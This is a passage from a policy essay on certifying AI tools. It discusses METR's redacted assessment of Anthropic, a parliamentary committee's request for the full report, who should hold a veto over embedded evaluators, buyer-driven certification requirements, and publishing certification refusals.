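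Readers still have to take the hidden evidence on trust. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss after the company's redactions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

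Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a public body. The same reasoning applies to certification, and medicines regulators already read companies' secret data and protect it. The developer should give the certifier everything the evaluator saw. If it refuses, the certifier should treat and list the claim as untested.

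### Who can refuse

All of these arrangements leave the final decision with the developer. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It compares the arrangement with resident examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and that a bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. The proposal may be useful, but a company should not make the final decision on the terms of its own oversight.

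Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The NHS app's ethics board had the same problem because it could not stop a release. The certifier needs a veto, though evaluators do not, and it has to receive the evaluators' findings before the developer's press office does.

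Where no law requires a certificate, a buyer can still insist on one. A national health service could refuse to install uncertified emergency tools, and insurers could refuse to pay for their use. American laboratories and manufacturers sought FDA authorisation for their Covid-19 tests partly because insurers would not pay without it. Such a requirement works only if the buyer is large and does not make exceptions.

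The certifier should publish its refusals along with its certificates. During the pandemic, the FDA said nothing about the products it turned down, which made it hard to answer its critics. A short notice naming the tool, the use and the requirement it failed would reveal few commercial secrets. It would also warn hospitals in other countries that the same developer may approach them next.
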